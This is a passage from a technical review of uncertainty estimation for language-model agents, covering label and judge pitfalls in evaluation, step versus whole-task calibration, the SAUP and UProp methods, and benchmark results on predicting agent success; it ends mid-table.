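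*The Illusion of Progress* found similar distortions. For Mistral's answers to search questions, length-normalised token probability had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs of both scores changed much less, and on trivia they were slightly higher with the judge's labels. In another test, repeating the content of Mistral's answers four times raised the AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.85 to 0.96, although the facts stayed the same.

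But length may also be real evidence that an answer is wrong. In the same paper, wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge decided which were wrong. The average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence and measured only a single answer, so length probably varied less. Measuring how well length predicts correctness requires labels that are not themselves affected by length.

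### Choosing the labels that favour a method

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher could improve a score's ranking by choosing a favourable labelling method. They compared 14 scores, two of which measured only length, on three sets of questions. For each score, they counted how often it ranked in the top three with results averaged over several LLM judges. They then repeated the count using whichever labelling method made that score look best.

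| Confidence score | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 13% | 44% |

A researcher who had invented the lowest-token score could make it look like one of the best methods half the time, instead of an eighth of the time, by choosing a favourable labelling method and threshold. This could happen without dishonesty, because published tests use many different labelling methods and thresholds, and the researcher may adopt those used in an earlier paper that favoured a similar score.

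Some errors come from the software. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the usual implementations of two other overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, return zero for short texts. ROUGE-2 does so if either text has fewer than two words, and BLEU if either has fewer than four. Most of the reference answers had only one or two words, so BLEU labelled even exact matches as wrong.

The reference answers can also be wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. One question asked who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year. Another asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the stored answer was "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "wild cat". These were the most suspicious cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. But with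 faults like these, a model that is confident and correct can still be counted as overconfident.

### Averaging judges and using checkable tasks

LLM judges add random variation of their own, because their verdicts can change with the prompt, the model or simply another sample. Ielanskyi and colleagues show what happens if such errors flip each label with probability p, regardless of the answer, and the two classes are balanced:

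measured AUROC = true AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

If p is 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. The better score still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, and chance can reverse the order in a finite test. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a margin of about ±0.08. Many of the differences papers report between methods are no larger than that.

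Their first remedy is to use several judges with different models and prompts, calculate AUROC separately for each, and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little. The verdicts for all their experiments cost only about $40 because each is just a word or two long. Averaging reduces random errors but can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

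A second remedy avoids judges by using tasks that a program can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with formal constraints, such as including certain words. On the writing tasks, judges asked whether a text meant the same as the reference gave misleading labels, because a text can satisfy every constraint and have nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges, when prompted to treat the reference as an example, gave labels that led to a ranking of the confidence scores at all like the one from the exact check.

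They also tried tests that need no correctness labels. In one, they shuffled more and more of the words in a passage and checked whether uncertainty about questions on the passage increased. This avoids labelling errors, but it measures how a score responds to damaged text rather than how well it detects wrong answers. Length normalisation improved results on this test but worsened them on almost every other, so a researcher who relied on this test alone might choose the wrong score for detecting errors.

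They combined these results using the Elo rating system from chess. Each combination of model and task counted as a game between two confidence scores, and the one with the better result won. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one of winning a game. No score was best on every kind of task. Because the ratings are calculated from these results, errors in the correctness labels can affect them too.

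### Calibration against a judge's verdicts

Many claims about open-ended answers therefore depend on a judge. Farquhar and colleagues' results for semantic entropy, for example, rest on GPT-4's verdicts.

Calibration is more sensitive to a judge's errors than ranking is. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy of a group of answers is p, the judge will accept

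0.95 · p + 0.20 · (1 − p)

of them. If half of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 57.5%. A method that gives these answers a score of 0.575 has no calibration error according to the judge, while a method that gives them the true probability, 0.5, looks underconfident. Recalibrating on such labels would make the second method worse. The two methods could still rank the answers equally well, and a judge whose errors are unrelated to the scores would show this correctly.

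Conformal guarantees also depend on who supplies the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto note that theirs holds for any definition of a supported claim, whether experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker decide what counts as supported. If a judge supplies the labels, an 80% guarantee means that the judge would find no false claim in at least 80% of the filtered replies. If exactly 80% pass and the judge has missed an error in one of every ten of those, only 72% of all replies both pass and are free of errors. A sample of human labels can reveal this gap and help correct it.

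Judges may also share biases with the scores they help to test. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model supplies both the verdicts and part of the confidence score, its errors in the two will probably coincide and make the score look better than it is. For example, a model could repeat a common misconception with 95% confidence and then, as the judge, mark it correct. A reference answer gives some protection, because the judge only has to compare the model's answer with it. There is usually no reference answer when an agent writes a research report or handles an unusual complaint, so the judge has to assess the work directly.

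## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole task

An analyst can score each of the many actions in an agent's run with the methods for single answers, but a company usually needs to know whether the whole task will succeed. Multiplying the scores can give a badly wrong estimate of this, even if every score is perfectly calibrated.

### Calibration for a step and for a run

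Lin and colleagues define the two kinds of calibration separately. Step calibration is ordinary calibration applied to each step's own goal, such as finding the right reservation. If the scores are calibrated, 80% of the steps scored 0.8 achieve their goals.

Trajectory calibration concerns a different score, rₜ, which estimates after step t how likely the whole task is to succeed. With y = 1 for a successful task, this score is calibrated if, for every step t and every value r,

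Pr(y = 1 | rₜ = r) = r

among the runs that reach step t. The condition has to hold at each step separately, because errors at different steps can cancel out. Suppose a score is 20 points too low at the start of every run and 20 points too high just before the agent changes the booking. The average error could be zero, yet the airline would be relying on the score at the moment when it is too high. The mix of runs also changes along the way. Easy requests finish early, so the runs still going at step 30 are mostly difficult ones.

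### Two calibrated steps and one coin

Suppose the airline agent has four steps, with calibrated scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.95. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all four right is the product of the scores, about 0.80. Lin and colleagues use a short example to show what happens when the steps are not independent.

An agent takes two steps, and the task succeeds only if both do. Both steps succeed if a single toss of a fair coin lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant score of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for both. Multiplying the two scores gives 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time.

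| How the errors are linked | Heads | Tails | True success rate | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps need heads | both succeed | both fail | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Step 1 needs heads, step 2 needs tails | only step 1 succeeds | only step 2 succeeds | 0 | 1/4 |

The step scores are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the right answer in both. What is missing is the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

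Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. With more than two steps, even the correlations between all the pairs aren't enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds.

Multiplication does work with a different set of numbers. Let qₜ be the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Then

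Pr(all steps succeed) = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

whatever the links between the steps. When both steps need heads, q₁ is 1/2 and q₂ is 1, so the product is 1/2, as it should be. The difficulty is in estimating these probabilities, because only runs without an earlier error provide evidence about qₜ. If each step succeeds 95% of the time after a clean start, only about 80 of 1,000 labelled runs will still be free of errors when they reach step 50.

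In practice, an analyst multiplies the scores the agent reports, which adds another source of error. If 20 steps each succeed 95% of the time but the agent reports 98%, the product of the reported scores is 0.67, while the product of the true rates is 0.36. Overconfidence makes the product too high, while errors that tend to occur together make it too low, as in the first row of the table. Lin and colleagues measured the two effects separately on chains of four arithmetic problems that a model answered in one conversation. Overconfidence changed the result by 0.47 and linked errors by only 0.05.

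### When the agent can try again

The coin example assumes that no later step can repair a failed one. This is true of some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person. But if the airline agent searches for flights on the wrong day, it may notice and search again. The task can then succeed despite the failed step, so the product of the q values gives only the chance that no step fails. Trajectory calibration doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares the score only with the final outcome.

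Lin and colleagues describe another option, which is to count a step as successful if the task can still be completed afterwards. The mistaken search would then count as a success, and an irreversible change to the wrong flight would count as a failure. Under this rule, the task succeeds exactly when every step does. The second row of the coin table is also no longer a counterexample. A first step that makes the second certain to fail now counts as a failure, so 1/2 is no longer a calibrated score for the first step.

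This rule is hard to apply during a run because nobody can observe then whether the task is still possible, the way they can check whether a search used the right date. It has to be estimated, which brings back the original problem.

### Linked errors in household tasks

Lin and colleagues found almost no earlier measurements of how strongly errors are linked in real agents, so they made their own on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Their agent was based on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and had up to 50 steps per task. It completed 512 runs of 134 different games.

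ALFWorld includes a hand-written planner that computes how many actions remain from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase the number of remaining actions. For the runs that reached a given step, they compared the product of the step success rates with the share of those runs that had made no errors so far. Most successful runs finished well before step 50, so the figures for that step mainly describe runs that failed.

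| Up to step | Product of step success rates | Observed error-free rate among runs that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 |

The product is too low at both points, and by step 50 the observed rate is about twice the product. Errors were concentrated in some runs, so more runs than expected had none.

The link behind this gap was weak at any one step. Lin and colleagues measured it as the correlation ρₖ between success at step k and a clean record up to that point. If pₖ is the overall success rate at step k and Rₖ₋₁ is the share of runs with no earlier errors, then

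qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer. With a success rate of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.08, the difference is half a percentage point when 90% of runs are clean and 2.4 points when 30% are. Such differences add up over dozens of steps.

The measured correlation was 0.079 across all runs. It fell to 0.035 when Lin and colleagues compared only repeated runs of the same game, which all have the same difficulty. Part of the gap in the table therefore exists because some games are harder than others, and only part because one error led to another. The correlation depended even more on the definition of a correct step. When a step had to bring the agent closer to its goal to count as correct, the correlation within games was 0.395. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no clear correlation under the lenient definition but a correlation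 of 0.265 under this strict definition.

None of these figures is the task success rate, which was 51% for Qwen. About 20 of its 201 runs with at least one error still succeeded. Nearly 70 runs failed without any step being counted as wrong, because the lenient definition accepts steps that achieve nothing, and an agent can run out of time on such steps without moving away from its goal.

In the same runs, the agent undid the damage from its first error in about 60% of cases, meaning that the remaining plan returned to its earlier length. Yet only 10% of the runs with an error ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used for recovery, although runs with errors may also have involved harder games.

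### Tools, data and users

Everything so far concerns errors in the agent's own actions. Some uncertainty comes from outside the model.

Suppose the airline's flight search reads from a copy of the database that is ten minutes old. The search shows a free seat at three o'clock, but another customer has just bought it. The agent has good reason to be confident, because the result is clear and its reasoning is correct. Lin and colleagues cite a study of safety-critical systems in which old data, unclear handovers to people and delays in coordination contributed more than model error to several failures. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) observes that most methods for agents use uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool, but not to handle errors in what the tool returns.

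Users are another source of uncertainty. A passenger who asks for a later flight may mention only after seeing the options that they have to arrive by five, or that they won't pay a change fee. Even a well-trained agent can't know this at the start, so its confidence in the first few steps is a poor predictor of whether it will satisfy the passenger.

### Adding up uncertainty about actions and observations

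Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, propose a formula that includes these outside sources. They describe a run as a sequence of turns. In each turn, the agent takes an action A, which may be a tool call or a message, and receives an observation O, which may be a tool result or the user's reply. The state E consists of the record of the run so far and the database, which the agent can see only through its tools. If U measures uncertainty, for example as entropy, the total for a run of T turns is

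U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. The terms in brackets cover the agent's next action and the observation that comes back. For a single question, the formula reduces to uncertainty about the question plus uncertainty about the answer, and most existing methods measure only uncertainty about the answer. Methods for reasoning over several steps add up or average the action terms and leave out the observation terms.

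The observation terms are difficult to estimate because nobody has a probability distribution for what a passenger will say. One shortcut is to use the probability that the agent's own model assigns to each of the passenger's messages. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, where a second language model simulates the user and its actual probabilities are available. The agent's estimates differed markedly from those probabilities, even though the agent and the simulated user were both language models. A human passenger would probably be even harder to predict.

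The formula also misses consistent tool errors. Its observation term measures how unpredictable a result is, so an outdated search that always returns the same wrong flight adds no uncertainty. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation may not suit unreliable observations, and suggest that such cases may need a separate measure of how much to trust each piece of evidence.

Their main objection to existing methods is that sums and averages treat every action alike. An agent can reduce its uncertainty by asking the passenger a question or checking the database, but in a sum, either action counts only as another turn. Suppose a passenger wants "the later flight" and is equally likely to mean the one at three o'clock or the one at six. One agent always books the three o'clock flight, and another always asks first.

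| Uncertainty, in bits | Agent that guesses | Agent that asks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's question | – | 0 |
| The passenger's reply | – | 1 |
| The booking | 0 | 0 |
| Total after the request | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of booking the right flight | 50% | close to 100% |

The agent that asks has the higher total, even though it is far more likely to succeed. In this example, including the observation terms makes the problem worse. The total measures how hard a run is to predict, not how likely it is to succeed. It also rises when the agent has several good options. If the agent could just as well ask for the payment method before or after it lists the flights, its next action is uncertain but nothing is wrong.

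Oh and colleagues therefore want an uncertainty estimate that depends on the kind of action the agent takes, so that gathering information can lower it. They sketch such a method in an appendix. In their tests, averages of the usual scores did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

### Whether one or two numbers are enough

In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go further and argue that no single number is enough to express the uncertainty of an agent that talks to people, and that splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts does not help much.

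One reason is that researchers disagree about what the two terms mean. In the airline example, one version of the model is certain that a ticket is economy and the other is certain that it is basic economy. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it depends on how many models remain plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. A third approach measures how far the case is from the training data, so the result depends on what the model was trained on.

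Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. It is supposed to be the irreducible part, but some researchers mean irreducible for the type of model in use, and others mean irreducible for any model. In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together, so the second estimate adds very little information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, including some on image classifiers, in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

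Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that an agent's ability to ask questions changes which uncertainty counts as reducible. This argument would apply even if better definitions and estimates fixed these problems. When the passenger asks for "the later flight", the request is ambiguous, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can remove it by asking, which makes it look epistemic. If the passenger replies "either, I don't know yet", the uncertainty seems irreducible again, until the agent thinks of another question. On this view, which Kirchhof and colleagues take from earlier work in engineering, the label depends only on whether somebody intends to reduce the uncertainty.

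They propose three directions for research instead:

- **Underspecification.** Agents should detect when the user has left out information or has not made the task clear. In one widely used set of Google queries, 56% of the test questions were ambiguous in this way. More training data would not solve this, because the missing information is known only to the user, if to anyone.
- **Interactive learning.** Agents should choose follow-up questions that reduce the uncertainty about the current request. Too many questions will drive the user away, and with too few the agent has to guess.
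- **Richer output.** Agents should explain which possibilities remain, why they cannot decide between them and what would settle the matter. The explanation has to reflect the model's real uncertainty, and a list of alternatives copied from similar cases in its training data would not.

An airline passenger would find "I can move you to three or six o'clock, which would you like?" more useful than "confidence 0.5". Kirchhof and colleagues expect this to be true in general, but they do not test it. They also accept that numbers are better when the recipient is another program. Software that lets the agent rebook only above a confidence of 0.9 needs a number, and converting a written explanation into a number would add a new source of error. An agent can provide both forms, so the case against numbers is stronger for conversations than for automatic thresholds.

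### SAUP: weighting the steps

Two methods try to produce a single number for a run while taking account of how its steps are connected. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, start from the observation that some steps matter more than others. Their method gives each step an uncertainty score Uᵢ and a weight Wᵢ, then combines them over the N steps as a root mean square:

U(run) = √((1/N) · Σᵢ (Wᵢ · Uᵢ)²)

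Squaring makes one very uncertain step count for more than it would in an ordinary average. Suppose the airline agent takes four steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.23 and the root mean square is 0.31. If the second step also has twice the weight of the others, the result is 0.61. A method that used only the last step would give 0.1.

SAUP computes its weights from two distances. One is between the original question and everything the agent has thought, done and seen so far, and it should grow if the agent drifts from the task. The other is between an action and the observation that follows, and it should be large if a search returns something irrelevant. A small language model trained on question answering computes both distances. In SAUP's simplest version, the weight is their sum.

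The main version feeds the distances into a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen state from a sequence of measurements. Here the state is whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. The model learns how agents move between these states, so its estimate for each step depends on the steps around it. People must label the steps of example runs to train it. Zhao and colleagues describe this labelling as slow, costly and prone to error, and warn that the weights may not transfer to complex new settings.

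SAUP accepts any uncertainty score for the individual steps, which makes it easy to adapt, but errors in those scores carry over to its estimate for the whole task. If the agent misreads a fare rule with complete confidence, Uᵢ is close to zero, and multiplying it by a large weight barely changes the result.

### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty about each decision into two parts. Write aₜ for the agent's decision at step t. Then

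H(aₜ) = H(aₜ | earlier decisions) + I(aₜ ; earlier decisions)

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces the uncertainty about the current one. The first part is intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is extrinsic uncertainty, which comes from those decisions.

Suppose the airline agent concludes in half of its runs that a ticket is economy and in the other half that it is basic economy. It always changes the booking if it concluded economy and always refuses if it concluded basic economy. The intrinsic uncertainty of this last step is zero, because the agent's conclusion determines its action, but the step inherits 1 bit of uncertainty from that conclusion. An ordinary score computed at the last step of one run would not include this inherited uncertainty.

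Computing the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp approximates it by sampling:

1. Sample ten possible decisions for the first step, choose one at random and carry it out.
2. Sample ten decisions for the next step, given what has happened so far, and continue in the same way until the run ends.
3. At each step, estimate the intrinsic part from the token probabilities of the ten samples. Estimate the inherited part from how much each earlier decision differed from the alternatives sampled alongside it.
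4. Repeat this for ten runs, adjust for their length and average the results.

In step 3, UProp assumes that similar decisions have similar consequences, and it measures similarity by comparing their text. It takes this shortcut instead of carrying out the rejected alternatives to see where they lead. For agents, the assumption can fail in both directions. Differently worded searches can find the same reservation, while "economy" and "basic economy" differ by one word and lead to opposite actions.

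Duan and colleagues found that intrinsic uncertainty was usually large in the first few steps and that inherited uncertainty dominated later. This is partly a result of their method, because later steps have more earlier decisions to inherit uncertainty from. That is also why they adjust for run length.

The method also assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that the same decisions always produce the same observations. It does not cover unreliable tools, outdated data or inconsistent users. The sampling also takes a lot of computation. With the default settings, a 30-step run requires 3,000 sampled decisions, and the agent carries out 300 of them, so an airline could do this only on a copy of its database.

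| | SAUP, simple weights | SAUP, learned weights | UProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of each step | any single-step score | any single-step score | token probabilities |
| Extra runs | none | none | ten by default, with ten samples per step |
| Labelled steps | none | needed for training | none |
| Other requirements | a model that measures distance | a model that measures distance | an environment that responds the same way each time |

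In their own tests, SAUP and UProp generally ranked runs better than scores designed for single answers did. But neither method produces a probability of success, so the airline would have to calibrate the scores on finished runs with known outcomes before comparing them with its threshold of 0.9. The leading closed models mostly don't provide token probabilities, so UProp cannot run on them as designed, and SAUP would have to use a step score that doesn't need them, such as the agent's stated confidence.

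## How well confidence scores predict whether an agent succeeds

No formula for combining step scores works for every agent, so researchers have to measure how well a score predicts success. They run an agent on a benchmark, compute a score for each run and compare the scores with the benchmark's record of successes and failures. In 2026, several groups tested scores commonly used for single answers this way, and the results varied widely between models and tasks.

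### Averages over a whole run

Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, a large open model, on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Retail agents cancel, change and return orders, and telecom agents fix problems with customers' phones. There are 114 tasks of each kind, and each model attempted every task once.

The researchers computed three scores for each run: the average negative log-probability of the agent's tokens, their average entropy, and the average of the confidence the agent stated at each turn. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

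| Agent and domain | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant correlation with success. The AUROC in the last row is very imprecise because Kimi failed only four telecom tasks, so a different score for one of those runs could change it by up to 0.25.

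The prompt for stated confidence was also poorly suited to predicting task success, because at each turn it had the agent give only the probability that its current response or action was correct. An airline agent could be right to ask for a payment method and to search for flights, and still book the wrong flight.

Averaging is another weakness because it gives a routine greeting as much weight as a database change. In the telecom domain, uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones.

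### Token probabilities and the choice of turn

Bouchard and Chauhan compared how well more scores predicted whether an agent's run succeeded, using five models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and MiniMax-M3. Their agents worked on the retail and telecom tasks, 50 airline tasks, and 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool use over several turns. Each agent attempted every task once at temperature zero.

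A token-probability score needs a rule for combining the scores from each turn. Suppose the airline agent takes four turns with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Using only the first or last turn gives 0.9, taking the average gives 0.7, and taking the minimum gives 0.3. None of these rules is obviously right.

The choice of which turns to score can reverse the result. On telecom tasks with Qwen3.5 9B, Bouchard and Chauhan found that sequence probability averaged over turns had an AUROC of 0.725. The same score from the first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.228, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. The model failed only 23 telecom tasks, so both figures are imprecise, but the gap between them is very large.

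A confidence score that predicts success in one domain can predict failure in another. Scoring each GPT-4o mini run by the lowest length-normalised probability of any turn gave an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. If a company discarded the telecom runs with the lowest scores, the remaining runs would succeed less often than if it had discarded the same number at random.

Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Chance could explain many of these, since only 21 had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.5.

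More elaborate weighting did not help. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP, which gives more weight to steps where the agent seems to have drifted from the task. Their best version had an average AUROC of 0.43 on the τ²-bench domains, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule, which used the sequence probability of the last turn. They do not treat this as a test of SAUP itself, because their records lacked the separate reasoning text and step labels that the original method uses.

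### Asking the agent to assess its own run

Self-assessment was more reliable. After the agent's last action, the model read the transcript, the policy and the tool descriptions, then assessed whether the agent had completed the task. The prompt included instructions to count wrong arguments and skipped confirmations as failures. The table shows the AUROC of P(True), the probability the model assigned to the answer "True".

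| Model | BFCL | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

P(True) ranked runs better than chance for every model in three of the four datasets, but for only two of the five models on airline tasks. Task skill does not explain the difference between models, since Qwen3.5 9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but only MiniMax-M3's scores were useful for identifying its failures. The airline estimates are also the least precise in the table because they come from only 50 tasks.

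Calibration varied just as much. For GPT-4o mini on telecom, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.05, but for other combinations of model and domain, the ECE of the self-assessment scores reached 0.56.

### Judging whether two runs reached the same outcome

Because matching tool names or closing messages can hide a wrong booking, Bouchard and Chauhan also had an LLM judge compare the outcomes of whole runs:

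1. The agent does the task once at temperature zero and three more times at a temperature of 0.7.
2. A small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, reads the original transcript alongside each repeat and decides whether the two runs reached the same outcome.
3. The score is the share of repeats with the same outcome as the original:

score = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[original run ≡ repeat j]

Here m is the number of repeats, and the bracket counts as 1 if the judge considers the runs equivalent and as 0 otherwise.

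The judge compares only the net effect of two runs. If one airline run books the six o'clock flight and then changes it to three o'clock, and another books three o'clock straight away, they are equivalent. Extra searches and different wording don't matter. If the passenger has several requests, the outcomes must match on all of them. If neither run resolves the request, they are equivalent only if they end the same way, for example if both hand the passenger over to a human.

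The judge has no access to the hidden task instructions or the benchmark's result, and it is prompted not to assess correctness. It therefore treats two runs that book the same wrong flight as equivalent.

Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the retail and airline databases. They counted two runs as equivalent if both reached the correct database state, and as not equivalent if only one did. Across 1,365 such pairs, 88% of those the judge labelled equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs. A larger Gemini model gave the same verdict on 91% of the airline pairs. Equivalence is most likely to mislead when both runs failed, but the check excludes those pairs because two wrong databases can be wrong in the same way or in different ways.

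The highest AUROC was 0.87, for Qwen3.5 9B on airline tasks, where the same model's P(True) scored 0.36. On these tasks, the best repeated-run score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen3.5 9B.

On telecom tasks with GPT-4o mini, the same method had an AUROC of only 0.34. The agent succeeded in 11% of those runs, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another, and an agent that fails the same way each time can look as reliable as one that succeeds. Across all τ²-bench tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs with two successes, 40% of pairs with two failures, and 22% of pairs with one of each.

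Resampling only the next action is much less informative. In a separate test on airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan kept GPT-4o mini's transcript fixed and sampled its next action five times at every decision. Agreement among the samples predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59. The test included only 12 successful runs, but the result is plausible because this method doesn't follow alternative actions to their outcomes.

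### What each kind of score costs

The table gives the extra computation that each kind of score requires for one task, together with its AUROC.

| Kind of score | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average of the best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on actions | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on closing messages | 3 | 6, to a small classifier | 0.60 | 0.83 |
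| Judged equivalence | 3 | 3, to the judge | 0.69 | 0.87 |

For every combination of model and dataset, Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best confidence score of each kind after seeing the results, then averaged the performance of those scores. A company has to choose its score beforehand, so it would usually do worse than these averages.

This also makes the comparison uneven. Token probabilities had at least a dozen versions to choose from and still came out near the bottom. Agreement on actions had four, while judged equivalence and agreement on closing messages had one each. Agreement on actions could therefore have scored slightly higher than judged equivalence only because it had more versions.

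Self-assessment is the best value, since it adds a single model call and predicts success almost as well as the methods that need three extra runs. Nearly all the cost of judged equivalence comes from repeating the runs, since the judge itself costs about $0.002 per task. More repeats might improve judged equivalence, as its average AUROC on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one repeat to 0.68 with three.

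None of these scores clearly predicts success better than the number of turns the agent took. Failed runs tend to be longer. MiniMax-M3, for example, averaged 12 turns on successful airline tasks and 19 on failed ones. Ranking shorter runs as more likely to succeed gives an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.78 on airline tasks, depending on the model. For three of the five models, that is better than every confidence score in the main comparison. Turn count was less consistent on retail and telecom tasks, where AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.83.

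A long run may fail because the task is difficult or because the agent keeps repeating the same steps. In either case, an airline using the agent can measure the run's length directly, so a confidence score that only falls as runs get longer adds no information.

### Forecasts made during a run

The final length of a run is known only when it ends, which is too late to prevent a wrong booking. Lin and colleagues therefore had the agent state at every step the probability that the whole task would succeed, and compared these estimates with the outcome.

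The agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions, taking at most six steps on each, and at each step it could only search for articles or give its answer. It also attempted simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps for each. In the table, the gap is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run | Calibration error, all steps together |
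|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.65 |

Both Qwen models were underconfident at first, while Gemini and Llama were overconfident from the start. All four became much more overconfident by the end.

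An agent's forecast can become overconfident even if it doesn't rise. At the first step on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B's average forecast was about 0.49, and 66% of the runs went on to succeed. At the sixth step, the average forecast was about 0.45, but only 2 of the 15 runs that got that far succeeded. The runs on easy questions had finished by then, and the agent hardly lowered its forecast for the difficult ones that remained. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the ALFWorld runs show the same change over far more steps.

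Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent large closed model in these comparisons, answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5 32B but was worse calibrated. Its late gap is based on only 13 forecasts because its runs averaged fewer than three steps. Lin and colleagues did not test it on the longer household tasks.

The agents also stated their confidence in each action on ALFWorld. This confidence was too low on average at every stage, whereas their forecasts for the whole task were too high near the end. Yet at the first wrong step of a run, their confidence in the action was still high, averaging 0.86 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.84 for Llama.

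### A baseline that knows only the step number

Lin and colleagues compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone. They fitted it on other runs with known outcomes. The table shows the ALFWorld results, with the forecasts from all steps scored together.

| Forecast | Qwen3.5 9B: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
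|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
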